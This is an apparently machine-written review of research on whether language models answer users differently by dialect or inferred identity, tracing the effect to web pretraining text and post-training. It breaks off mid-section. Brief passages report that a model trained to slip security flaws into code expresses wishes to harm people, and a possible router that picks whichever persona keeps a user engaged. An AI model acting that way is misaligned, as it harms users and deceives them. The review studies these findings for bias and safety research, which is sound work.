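# Persona Differences in Pre-trained Language Models: Demographic Associations from Web Text and What Safety Tuning Removes

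## The hypothesis and the training stages it concerns

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, judge and answer people differently depending on the background they infer from a message. The cue may be a dialect, a name, an occupation or a stated identity. One hypothesis is that these persona differences come from the web text the models are trained on. That text links ways of speaking with kinds of people, and kinds of people with the replies they tend to receive. On this hypothesis, a model learns these links as it learns to predict the text, and the later training that turns it into an assistant leaves many of them in place.

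A tenant writes to a chatbot: "My landlord be cutting the heat off at night and he ain't answered none of my messages. Can I hold back some of the rent?" The message is in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, in which "be cutting" means the action is habitual. A second tenant with the same problem writes in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools and publishers treat as the norm: "My landlord keeps cutting the heat off at night and he hasn't answered any of my messages. Can I hold back some of the rent?"

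Neither tenant mentions race, and the law on withholding rent is the same for both, yet one might get the rule with its conditions and the other a couple of encouraging sentences. A human adviser might do this out of prejudice, or from a guess about which answer would be welcome. For a language model, the explanation has to involve its training. An association between a group and a trait is overt if it appears when someone names the group, and covert if it appears only when something like dialect implies the group. The explanation also has to account for the covert stereotypes about AAE speakers that researchers have found in models that avoid overt ones.

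### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large corpus of text. At each position in a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on the kind of document the question seems to come from.

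All training after that, up to the finished assistant, is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference tuning follows, using judgements of which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those judgements to train a separate reward model to score replies, and the original model then learns to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as training the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. Some developers add a round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule, such as a check on the answer to a maths problem, replaces the reward model.

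The judgements in preference tuning need not come from people. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *OLMo-Detect* describes a pipeline in which GPT-4o scored candidate replies for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. For the reasoning version of OLMo 2's successor, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes using no judge at this step. The chosen reply came from a large model and the rejected reply from a much smaller one. Because both recipes compare two replies to the same prompt, they do not compare the reply to the AAE tenant with the reply to the SAE tenant. The training therefore has little basis for correcting a gap between those two replies unless the gap also makes one reply in a pair look worse than the other.

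Safety tuning is the part of post-training that aims to reduce harmful, biased or dangerous replies. It is defined more by this purpose than by a particular stage of training, and its share of the data can be small. In the mix that Ettinger and colleagues list for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, safety prompts make up 89,642 of 2,268,468 SFT examples (about 4%) and 11,881 of 200,000 DPO examples (about 6%). A few per cent of the examples can still change behaviour considerably, but most of what post-training teaches about how to talk to a user comes from data on chat, mathematics, code and following instructions.

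The two phases are also less distinct than the definitions suggest. Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on a further 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage that included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A persona difference in such a base model arises before post-training, but it may not come from raw web text alone.

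### Why predicting text involves modelling its authors

The hypothesis requires a reason why a model trained to predict text would track who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) offers one, using a toy encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's writers believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

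The encyclopedia contradicts itself, so a network that learned only how common each proposition is would predict badly. After a few sentences from the first camp, the next sentence is most likely to be another that the first camp believes. The network learned to predict this way without authorship labels. Andreas trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction). The probe identified the author's camp with 98% accuracy after five tokens of an unseen article. Setting the network's starting state to the average state for the first camp's articles made it produce that camp's propositions 89% of the time.

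Andreas draws two claims from this and from a survey of work on larger models. When predicting text, a model sometimes infers an approximate, partial picture of the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote it, and that picture then shapes what the model writes next. The second claim matters as much as the first, because a model that could tell AAE from SAE but didn't use the difference would treat both tenants alike.

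One of the paper's examples illustrates the two claims with a version of GPT-3. A character named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt makes Pat a physicist, the model continues with the prediction that both will fall at the same rate. When the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then adds that this is wrong. So the model had the correct physics available in both cases, and what it had Pat predict depended on who Pat was. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a poor answer may be capable of a better one. Andreas cautions that real models make such inferences unreliably, and that a model trained on authors who disagree has no single set of beliefs of its own.

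*Simulators*, a post published the same year by the pseudonymous writer janus, put a similar idea in more general terms. It separates the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes that appear in its output. The simulator is like the laws of physics and the simulacra are like the objects that obey them, in that one rule can govern how many different things develop from different starting points. A predictor can therefore simulate agents with any aims, including incompetent agents, and getting better at prediction does not limit it to better characters. The post treats the prompt as evidence that the model uses to narrow down what kind of text it is in, and a dialect is evidence of this sort.

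### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) applied the idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and credit Andreas and janus, among others, with the underlying idea. Their theory, the persona selection model, holds that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, which are characters with their own knowledge, manner and dispositions, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character.

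On this account, a training example teaches the model a reply and also gives it evidence about the kind of character who would give that reply. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a model trained to slip security flaws into code may also express a wish to harm people, since many characters who would sabotage code unasked are malicious. The same examples no longer have that broad effect when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it on request is little evidence of anyone's character.

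Other studies also support the claim that personas predate post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions in the activations of OLMo-3-7B that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous, and could do so within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early pretraining still brought out the traits in the fully post-trained model when used for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Post-training had weakened the traits, mostly at the DPO stage, but had not removed the directions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base models and in their instruction-tuned versions. Neither result shows that a model links such traits or emotions to the dialect of the person it is answering.

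How much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers is an open question, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge in describing a range of views. At one end, the language model has no aims of its own, and any apparent goals belong to a character it simulates. At the other end, the model has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training builds a simple router that decides which persona to bring forward. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, for example, the router might learn to search for whichever persona engages the current user.

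Some of their own evidence counts against the purest version of the hypothesis, in which post-training only changes the probabilities of characters the base model already had. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised it a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a repugnant one if it landed tails, then let it continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though it was writing as the user rather than as the Assistant. The base model stayed near even odds across many variants of the test. They also cite studies that found a small share of internal features specific to post-trained models, some of them tied to refusal. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary, also questions whether the hypothesis will hold in the future, since longer and heavier post-training may make assistants less like any persona.

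The router is the most interesting of these possibilities for persona differences. If the model learned a rule in post-training for choosing a persona to suit each user, its replies would depend on the user's apparent background even if the web text contained no such dependence.

### The speaker and the character that answers

As stated, the persona selection model mostly describes the Assistant. It covers the user much less, and the tenants' problem involves both. "Persona difference" can refer to a difference in either, and the literature does not distinguish the two. Moskvoretskii and colleagues remark that nobody has yet defined "persona" precisely for language models.

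Let s stand for the speaker, meaning the kind of person the model takes the writer to be, and let c stand for the character that answers. The speaker model is what the language model has inferred about the writer and represents in its activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) calls this the "user model" and displays it to users on a screen. A model might hold different pictures of the two tenants and still answer both as the same careful housing adviser, or it might answer one as the adviser and the other as a sympathetic neighbour who knows little law. In an example that Marks and colleagues give for another purpose, a model trained to deny knowing about a recent event could simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops before the event. If it switches, the user still doesn't get the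 answer, even though no character is withholding it.

Many experiments on personas concern c alone, because the researcher tells the model whom to play. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute at a time in these instructions and compared models before and after training. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened the effect of the assigned attribute in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. DPO came closer to scaling all the effects by the same factor. These results are evidence against the idea that post-training strengthens or weakens all persona effects together, though they do not show how a model treats a woman who writes to it.

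An idealised formula keeps the parts separate. Write x for the text the model has received and y for a possible reply:

p(y|x) = Σₛ Σ_c p(s|x) · p(c|s,x) · p(y|c,s,x)

The first factor, p(s|x), is the probability that the text comes from a speaker of kind s. The second is the probability that character c answers, given that speaker and that text. The third is the probability that this character gives reply y. It also depends on s because one character may speak differently to different people, as a doctor does to a child and to a colleague. Multiplying the three factors and summing over every kind of speaker and every character gives the overall probability of the reply.

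Mathematically, this is the rule for splitting a probability into cases, and it holds however s and c are defined. It becomes a claim about language models only if we also assume that their activations represent something like s and c, and that training can change one factor while leaving the others roughly the same. No one has shown that a model computes this sum. In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) build on the persona selection model and use a similar split between selecting a persona and acting it out. They point out that the split describes a model's overall behavior and need not match separate parts inside it. Their version has no separate term for the speaker.

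### A worked example

A small cue can be strong evidence of who wrote a text. Suppose type A writers produce 5% of all texts, and a certain dialect feature occurs in 40% of their texts and 1% of everyone else's. Out of 10,000 texts, type A writers produce 500, of which 200 contain the feature. Everyone else produces 9,500, of which 95 contain it. Type A writers therefore produce 200 of the 295 texts with the feature, or about 68%. Seeing the feature raises the probability that the writer is type A from 5% to about 68%, even though most type A texts do not contain it.

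Suppose next that a simplifying character, one who leaves out conditions and technical terms, answers type A writers 60% of the time and other writers 20% of the time. When the feature is present, the chance that this character answers is 0.68 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.20, or about 47%. When the feature is absent, the probability of type A falls to about 3%, and the chance that this character answers is about 21%.

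The last factor is how each character replies. Suppose the simplifying character omits the conditions on withholding rent in 90% of its replies, while the other characters omit them in 30%. A tenant whose message has the feature then gets an incomplete answer about 58% of the time, against 43% for a tenant whose message lacks it. This difference can arise without any hostility towards type A writers or any mention of them. It shrinks at each step, from 65 percentage points in the guess about the speaker to 26 in the choice of character and roughly 15 in the replies. A strong inference about the speaker could therefore have only a modest effect on any one measure of what the model writes.

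### What post-training could change

Post-training might act on this chain in three places. It could stop the inference about the speaker, so that dialect no longer changes p(s|x). It could keep the inference but cut its link to the reply, so that every kind of speaker meets the same mix of characters behaving in the same way. Or it could change replies only where the text names an identity, and leave the route through dialect as it was. With the invented numbers, and assuming training brings type A writers to the 20% that others already had, the chance of meeting the simplifying character would be as follows.

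| Effect of post-training | Feature absent | Feature present | Writer states being type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 47% | 60% |
| Stops the inference from dialect | 22% | 22% | 60% |
| Cuts the link from speaker to reply | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Changes replies only where identity is named | 21% | 47% | 20% |

A test that names the group gives the same result for the last two rows, so a developer who relied on it could not tell a model that had lost the bias from one that had kept it for dialect. A test that uses dialect separates those two rows but not the second and third, where dialect makes no difference. Probing the model's internals would help there, since a probe should still be able to read the type of speaker from the dialect if training has only cut the link, but not if training has stopped the inference. Actual post-training may well do some of each, unevenly across groups.

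Two other explanations could account for gaps between the tenants without this history. Post-training itself may create the differences, for instance by rewarding different replies for different kinds of user. Models may also be worse at unfamiliar text, so a dialect that is rare in the corpus gets poorer replies whether or not the model has inferred anything about the writer.

If the first rival explanation fully accounted for the gap, base models would not show one. The second would act through the last factor of the formula, where the wording of x can affect the reply even when s and c are fixed. Marks and colleagues allow for failures of that kind. They attribute oddities such as miscounting the letters in a word to limits of the underlying model, which can make it play a character badly without changing which character it plays.

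## How web text links ways of speaking to kinds of people

If persona differences come from web text, that text must contain the links a model learns, and it could do so in several ways. People write in their own dialect about their own lives, so the dialect comes to predict certain topics and opinions. People also write about others, as when a news story refers to a plumber as "he". Some writers imitate a dialect they don't speak, to mock it or to sell something. Where a page contains a conversation, a model can learn what kind of answer tends to follow what kind of post.

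In the formula from the previous section, a group's own writing and imitations of it shape the guess about the speaker, p(s|x), and writing about the group links that speaker to traits. The other two factors describe how the answer depends on the person asking, and conversations are the only direct evidence of this in a corpus. The studies below mostly cover writing by and about groups and hardly cover replies.

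### How much African American English the corpora contain

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open pretraining corpora for AAE. They used a classifier that other researchers built in 2016 from US census data on race and ethnicity and 60 million tweets with known locations. It gives the probability that a document is in AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or some other variety. They counted a document as AAE when that was the most likely of the four. They analysed a 250 GB sample of each of the four largest corpora.

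| Corpus | Documents | Share classified as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 3.1 billion | 0.02% |
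| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |

The lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has the highest share of AAE, and FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, has the lowest. Some of the sampled figures are rough, and the raw counts that Deas and colleagues list would give about 0.13% for Olmo-mix and 0.39% for RedPajama-v2. AAE makes up a far smaller share of the corpora than its speakers do of the US population, whichever figures are used.

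Even these shares may be too high. Three native AAE speakers with a background in linguistics read a total of 1,054 C4 texts. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, and a page that repeats "Lil Wayne" can apparently score highly without containing a sentence of AAE.

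C4 has about 60,000 documents with an AAE probability of at least 0.5. Weighting the annotators' rates by the number of documents at each probability level suggests that about 25,000 of them contain AAE. The true total could be much larger, because many more documents fell below 0.5 but still had AAE as their most likely label.

This rarity makes the speaker harder to infer. In the earlier example, type A writers produced 5% of all texts, and a single dialect feature raised the probability of type A to 68%. If they produced 0.07%, as in C4, the same feature would raise it to only about 3%. Two such features, if independent, would raise it to about 53%. The first tenant's message has at least two, the habitual "be" and the multiple negation in "ain't answered none". But features of a dialect tend to occur together, including in other varieties that share them, so the second would add less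 than that calculation assumes. A model also needn't apply the corpus-wide share when it reads a chat message. On these figures, a strong inference from dialect is possible, but it probably takes several cues or one that few other writers use.

### Lyrics, advertising and imitation

What a model learns from so little AAE depends on where the text comes from. Deas and colleagues could match only 5% of the C4 texts labelled AAE to a list of popular websites. Most of these came from entertainment sites, and many others came from technology sites, a category that includes social media and forums. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4, and nearly 15% in the version without its blocklist, shared a run of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. An eight-token match can be an ordinary phrase, which would inflate the count. But the method also misses songs outside the collection and lyrics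 with different spellings, such as "goin" for "going", so Deas and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound.

Song lyrics are real AAE, but they are a performance and differ from the way someone asks a chatbot about rent. A model trained on AAE mainly from lyrics could associate the topics and attitudes of songs with anyone who uses AAE. The audit doesn't test this.

Much of the rest may not come from AAE speakers. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and that 70% of those had no human author. The remainder included forum posts with exaggerated AAE features and companies' social media posts, such as one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below." In an earlier study, annotators judged only 21% of human-written AAE texts to be unnatural or probably not human.

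During pretraining, a model learns from imitations of AAE just as it learns from genuine AAE, because the training objective doesn't distinguish them. The kind of person it links with AAE could therefore be based partly on how advertisers or parodists imagine AAE speakers. The classifier also labelled some text in other varieties as AAE, including a passage of Hawaiian Creole, and a model might confuse these varieties with AAE too.

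The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a language model to write. These figures deserve little weight as measurements, because Deas and colleagues deliberately left the terms loosely defined to capture each annotator's own view, and the annotators hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, they scored −0.02 for stereotypes and 0.19 for appropriateness, compared with 0.62 for whether the writer was a native speaker. The evidence that much of the AAE in C4 is imitation is therefore considerably better than the evidence on how much of it is demeaning.

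### What the filters remove

Developers' filtering accounts for some of the shortage. C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages that Google used to train its T5 model, excludes every document containing a word on a blocklist originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions, using the same dialect classifier. The blocklist had removed 42% of AAE documents and 32% of Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of White-aligned ones. In the later counts by Deas and colleagues, the number of AAE documents falls 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

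One reason is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues point out that whether such a word offends depends on who says it, which a blocklist doesn't take into account. The list also removed a lot of harmless text. In a sample of 100,000 excluded documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. When Dodge and colleagues read 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

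A filter like this changes both what a model could learn about a group and how much. The annotators in *Data Caricatures* found higher rates of stereotyped and inappropriate text in the unfiltered version of C4, so the blocklist removed some of the text it was meant to remove. It also changed the mix of grammar. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent AAE feature in the unfiltered text but was much less frequent in C4. Since such features vary by region and class, the filter removes more of the writing of some AAE speakers than of others.

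More recent corpora rely on trained filters that score each page for language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of these filters on equal numbers of AAE and White-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing. The AAE documents in this test were ones that the dialect classifier rated at least 0.8 likely to be AAE. In C4, the annotators had found AAE features in fewer than a third of such documents, and many of the rest were keyword lists, which a quality filter should remove. Some of the gap may therefore come from junk pages that the classifier mistook for AAE.

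A second test avoids this problem by using text from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural AAE conversation than tweets or lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. But such transcripts are scarce on the open web, so a filter that tends to keep them has few to keep.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes models' failures with AAE as a direct result of this shortage. That is plausible, but the paper cites the corpus audit as support, which did not involve training or testing a language model. A shortage of AAE would also support the explanation that models are just worse at unfamiliar text.

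### Comparing the corpus with the model

A corpus can contain a stereotype that a model never learns, so some researchers have measured both. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to a question-answering version of T5. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. Across 15 ethnicities, the model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources could change what a model learns. Dodge and colleagues say they did not show a causal link. The evidence is also limited because the comparison covers only two groups and the model had further training on questions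 and answers.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, compared many more items. From a random sample of 10 billion tokens of OLMo's training data, they extracted a thousand passages mentioning each of a set of occupations and sports. GPT-5 labeled the gender of the worker or player in each passage, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on 250 of the passages. They then gave OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model first-person messages from users who mentioned the same jobs and sports, and used probes on its activations to estimate which gender it had inferred.

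The share of women in the training text correlated with the gender the model inferred, at r = 0.795 for occupations and r = 0.776 for sports, so it statistically accounts for about 60% of the variation in each. The passages describe people in the third person, but the model infers the gender of the user. If the model learned these links from such passages, it applied what others write about nurses to anyone who says they are a nurse. The hypothesis needs this step because outsiders write much of what a corpus contains about a group.

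The result is only a correlation, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say. They did not change the training text to see whether the model's inferences would change too. Many kinds of text reflect who does which job, so the model could have learned the association from passages that never state anyone's gender, or from examples in later training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar match between web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and three models from other developers. All the models may have learned from similar web pages, but the match would also appear if each had learned from different text about the same world.

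### Changing the pronouns

Retraining on altered text avoids this problem. In an early example, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the *Pythia* family of models together with the exact order of their training data. For four of the models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7% of pretraining (21 billion tokens) on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They also repeated the last 21% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

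They measured the effect with WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to link the pronoun to one of the two occupations, and a biased model chooses the stereotypical pairing more often. Training on the altered text reduced this bias at every model size, and the largest model ended up choosing pairings that went against the stereotype more often. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, a second test of gender bias, though those results were noisy.

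This shows that pronouns in pretraining text can cause or remove gender bias in a model. But Biderman and colleagues changed masculine pronouns everywhere, not only near occupations, so part of the effect may be that the models became more likely to write "she" about anyone.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made the change more selective. They first looked for WinoBias sentences where OLMo 2 got the stereotypical version right and the other version wrong. They then swapped pronouns only in training documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences, towards "she" for occupations the model treated as male and "he" for those it treated as female. They retrained a 1-billion-parameter model over 500 steps and a 7-billion-parameter model over 150, both early in pretraining. They repeated each run three times because even identical runs gave slightly different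 results.

Bias fell in both models and for both groups of occupations, but it did not disappear. The pronoun only had to appear in the same document as the occupation, and did not have to refer to the person who held it. A link this loose is enough to change a model's bias, so a model could learn a stereotype from a corpus in which no sentence states it.

Another of their experiments suggests why such links may be hard to remove. Nadkarni and colleagues tried to stop OLMo 2 from learning certain facts during a stretch of training by replacing every document that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The model still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher on those facts than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. It stopped learning them entirely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was between 17% and 44%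 of the documents. If demographic associations work similarly, deleting the pages where a group and a stereotype appear together would leave much of the association intact.

The two pronoun experiments establish that third-person text can teach a model to link a gender with an occupation, but they do not establish whether the model would then answer a woman differently. Neither experiment involved dialect or followed the altered models through post-training.

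### How a model extends what it learns about a group

A model will rarely have seen an AAE speaker ask about rent law, so to treat that speaker differently, it must generalize from other topics. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested when a model can do this, using arithmetic written by invented authors, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*.

Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on lines of arithmetic from seven authors, with a token at the start of each line naming its author. Each operator in the data has a true meaning and a false one. For instance, an operator might truly mean addition, so 3 and 2 give 5, while some authors treat it as subtraction and write 1. Three authors used all four operators in training. The other four authors never used the last operator, so the network had to predict which meaning each of them would give it.

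The data had two versions, which differed only in the three authors who used all four operators. In one, two of them were mostly truthful across all four and the third was mostly untruthful. A network trained on this version predicted that a truthful author would be truthful with the unseen operator and an untruthful one would be untruthful. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about a different pair of operators. The network trained on that version showed no clear pattern, and it even predicted that the most truthful of the other authors would get the unseen operator wrong. So a model has to see traits go together across people, not just see what individuals write, before it can treat a group as a type.

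Joshi and colleagues also applied simple probes to the activations of the network that had learned from clustered authors. Whichever author the network was continuing, the probes could recover both the true answer and the false one, much more accurately than the answer to an unrelated operation. This fits the example from Andreas in which GPT-3 had the right physics available but gave a character the wrong prediction.

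If AAE in web text comes largely from songs, adverts and jokes, then its traits do occur together, and the experiment suggests that a model could extend them to a question about rent. However, a token identified each author, so the network never had to infer who was writing from how they wrote, which is the most important step for dialect. The network also continued the author's own text rather than answering someone else.

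Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, questions that invite common misconceptions. Using a probe on the model's activations before it began to answer, they could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. They suggest that the probe detected either the style of the question or a false assumption in it. If it detected style, the result is close to what the hypothesis claims, but they did not separate the two explanations.

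### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

Testing the rival explanation, that post-training creates persona differences, requires varying pretraining and post-training independently. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instruction dataset and on the other's. They ran each combination three times and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Most were biases in reasoning, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, but the set also included stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

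Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from the base model than from the instruction data. On a measure of how well each model fits its group, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other people showed the same pattern.

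This counts against the view that fine-tuning data alone decides which biases a model has. It is weaker evidence that the corpus shapes those biases than the paper's title implies. A score of 0.104 means that the groups overlap heavily, and the two base models differ in architecture and training objective as well as in training text. Even models trained on the same corpus can form somewhat different associations. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared models trained on the same text, some to predict the next word and others to fill in a hidden word. The second kind chose gender-neutral pronouns more often, although both kinds favoured male ones. The two kinds need different tests, which could account for some of the difference.

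The scores reported by Itzhak and colleagues also make it harder to test the hypothesis with base models. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability sways judgements of a valid argument, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 after, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Neither base model showed much bias, yet the two models still mostly moved in these opposite directions when the researchers swapped their instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency which fine-tuning brings out. If they are right, a base model with no visible gap between dialects would not prove that post-training created the gap found later. They fine-tuned the models only to imitate example replies, and did not test preference tuning or dialect.

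### Replies in the corpus

None of the audits and experiments above tests whether web text shows different people receiving different kinds of reply, which is the most specific part of the hypothesis. Deas and colleagues classified whole documents without separating posts from replies. The pronoun experiments changed descriptions of people, and the invented authors in Joshi and colleagues' study never addressed one another.

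Forum users may answer an AAE speaker more briefly, more warmly or with less technical detail than they would answer someone else. But the AAE in these corpora offers limited evidence of this, since song lyrics and adverts contain no replies. When AAE speakers do post on forums, the people who answer may well be AAE speakers too, so a model could learn to answer AAE in AAE without learning to give worse answers. Topic also complicates the comparison, because discussions of music and tenancy law get different replies whoever starts them.

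To measure the pattern, researchers would have to compare replies to similar questions written in different dialects. To show that models learn from it, they could swap the replies between dialects, retrain a model and see whether its answers change. Even a negative result would not fully rule out the hypothesis. A model might combine what it has learned about a group with general habits of conversation, such as simplifying for people who seem to know less, and so treat AAE speakers differently even if no one in the corpus had.

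## How models represent the person they are talking to

Associations learned from web text can affect a user only if the model infers something about that user and uses the inference in its reply. Researchers use linear probes to look for these inferences and steering to test whether they affect the reply.

### How probing and steering work

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers read and add to. To train a linear probe for gender, researchers collect messages whose writers' gender they know. They run each message through the model and record the activation at one layer, usually for the last token, because that token can draw on the whole message. The model itself stays the same. The probe is a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation h, and a constant b:

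p(woman|h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is high for women's messages and low for men's. The researchers then test the probe on messages that were not used in training.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe had learned weights of 1.5 and −1, with a constant of zero. The total would be 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2, which the probe would convert to a probability of about 88% that the writer is a woman.

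The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations. To steer the model, researchers change h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. In the example, moving the activation 2.2 units against the probe's direction lowers the reading from 88% to 12%. This shift necessarily changes the reading, which is calculated from the activation, but it may not change the reply, because the later layers may not use that direction. If the reply changes more than it does after a shift of the same size in a random direction, the probe's direction affects what the model writes.

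### From stated identity to names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who also compared OLMo's guesses about gender with its training text, trained probes on four conversational models. They wrote 2,500 synthetic messages in which users state their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each message also describes someone else, as in "I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probes had to learn which attributes belonged to the user. A quarter of the messages were in ten languages other than English.

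On new messages of this kind, the probes scored above 0.98 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random message from one group above a random message from the other, so guessing would score 0.5. High scores are unsurprising when the user has just stated the answer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a more interesting test by applying the same probes, without retraining, to messages that gave only a name, a job or a taste.

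For Magistral, a French model, the probes' readings matched US census data on which first names are male or female (0.989) and which surnames are most common among Black or White Americans (0.984). For jobs, the table gives rank correlations between the probes' readings and official US figures on 50 occupations.

| Model | Inferred gender and share of women in the job | Inferred class and hourly wage |
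|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B (China) | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (US) | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B (France) | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The third comparison was with a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. GPT-OSS put 80.3% of pairs of items in the same order as the respondents on gender and race, and 68.3% on class. Agreement on class was barely above chance for music (52.6%) and clothes (51.2%).

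Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then steered the models. As they pushed activations further along the race direction, the models' answers to whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria moved from one country to the other. Steering along the gender direction similarly changed their guesses between the names Luna and Max, and steering along the class direction changed their guesses between Manhattan and the South Bronx. These results show that the directions affect the models' guesses about the user, but not that they change the advice the models give.

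### Careers advice from GPT-5

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a separate test on GPT-5 and GPT-OSS. They used 200 pairs of jobs, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job, and asked five times per pair which job would suit the user. In one condition, users stated their gender, as in "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?" In the other, the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation) included a remembered fact about the user, such as playing a sport that the probes had linked with men or with women.

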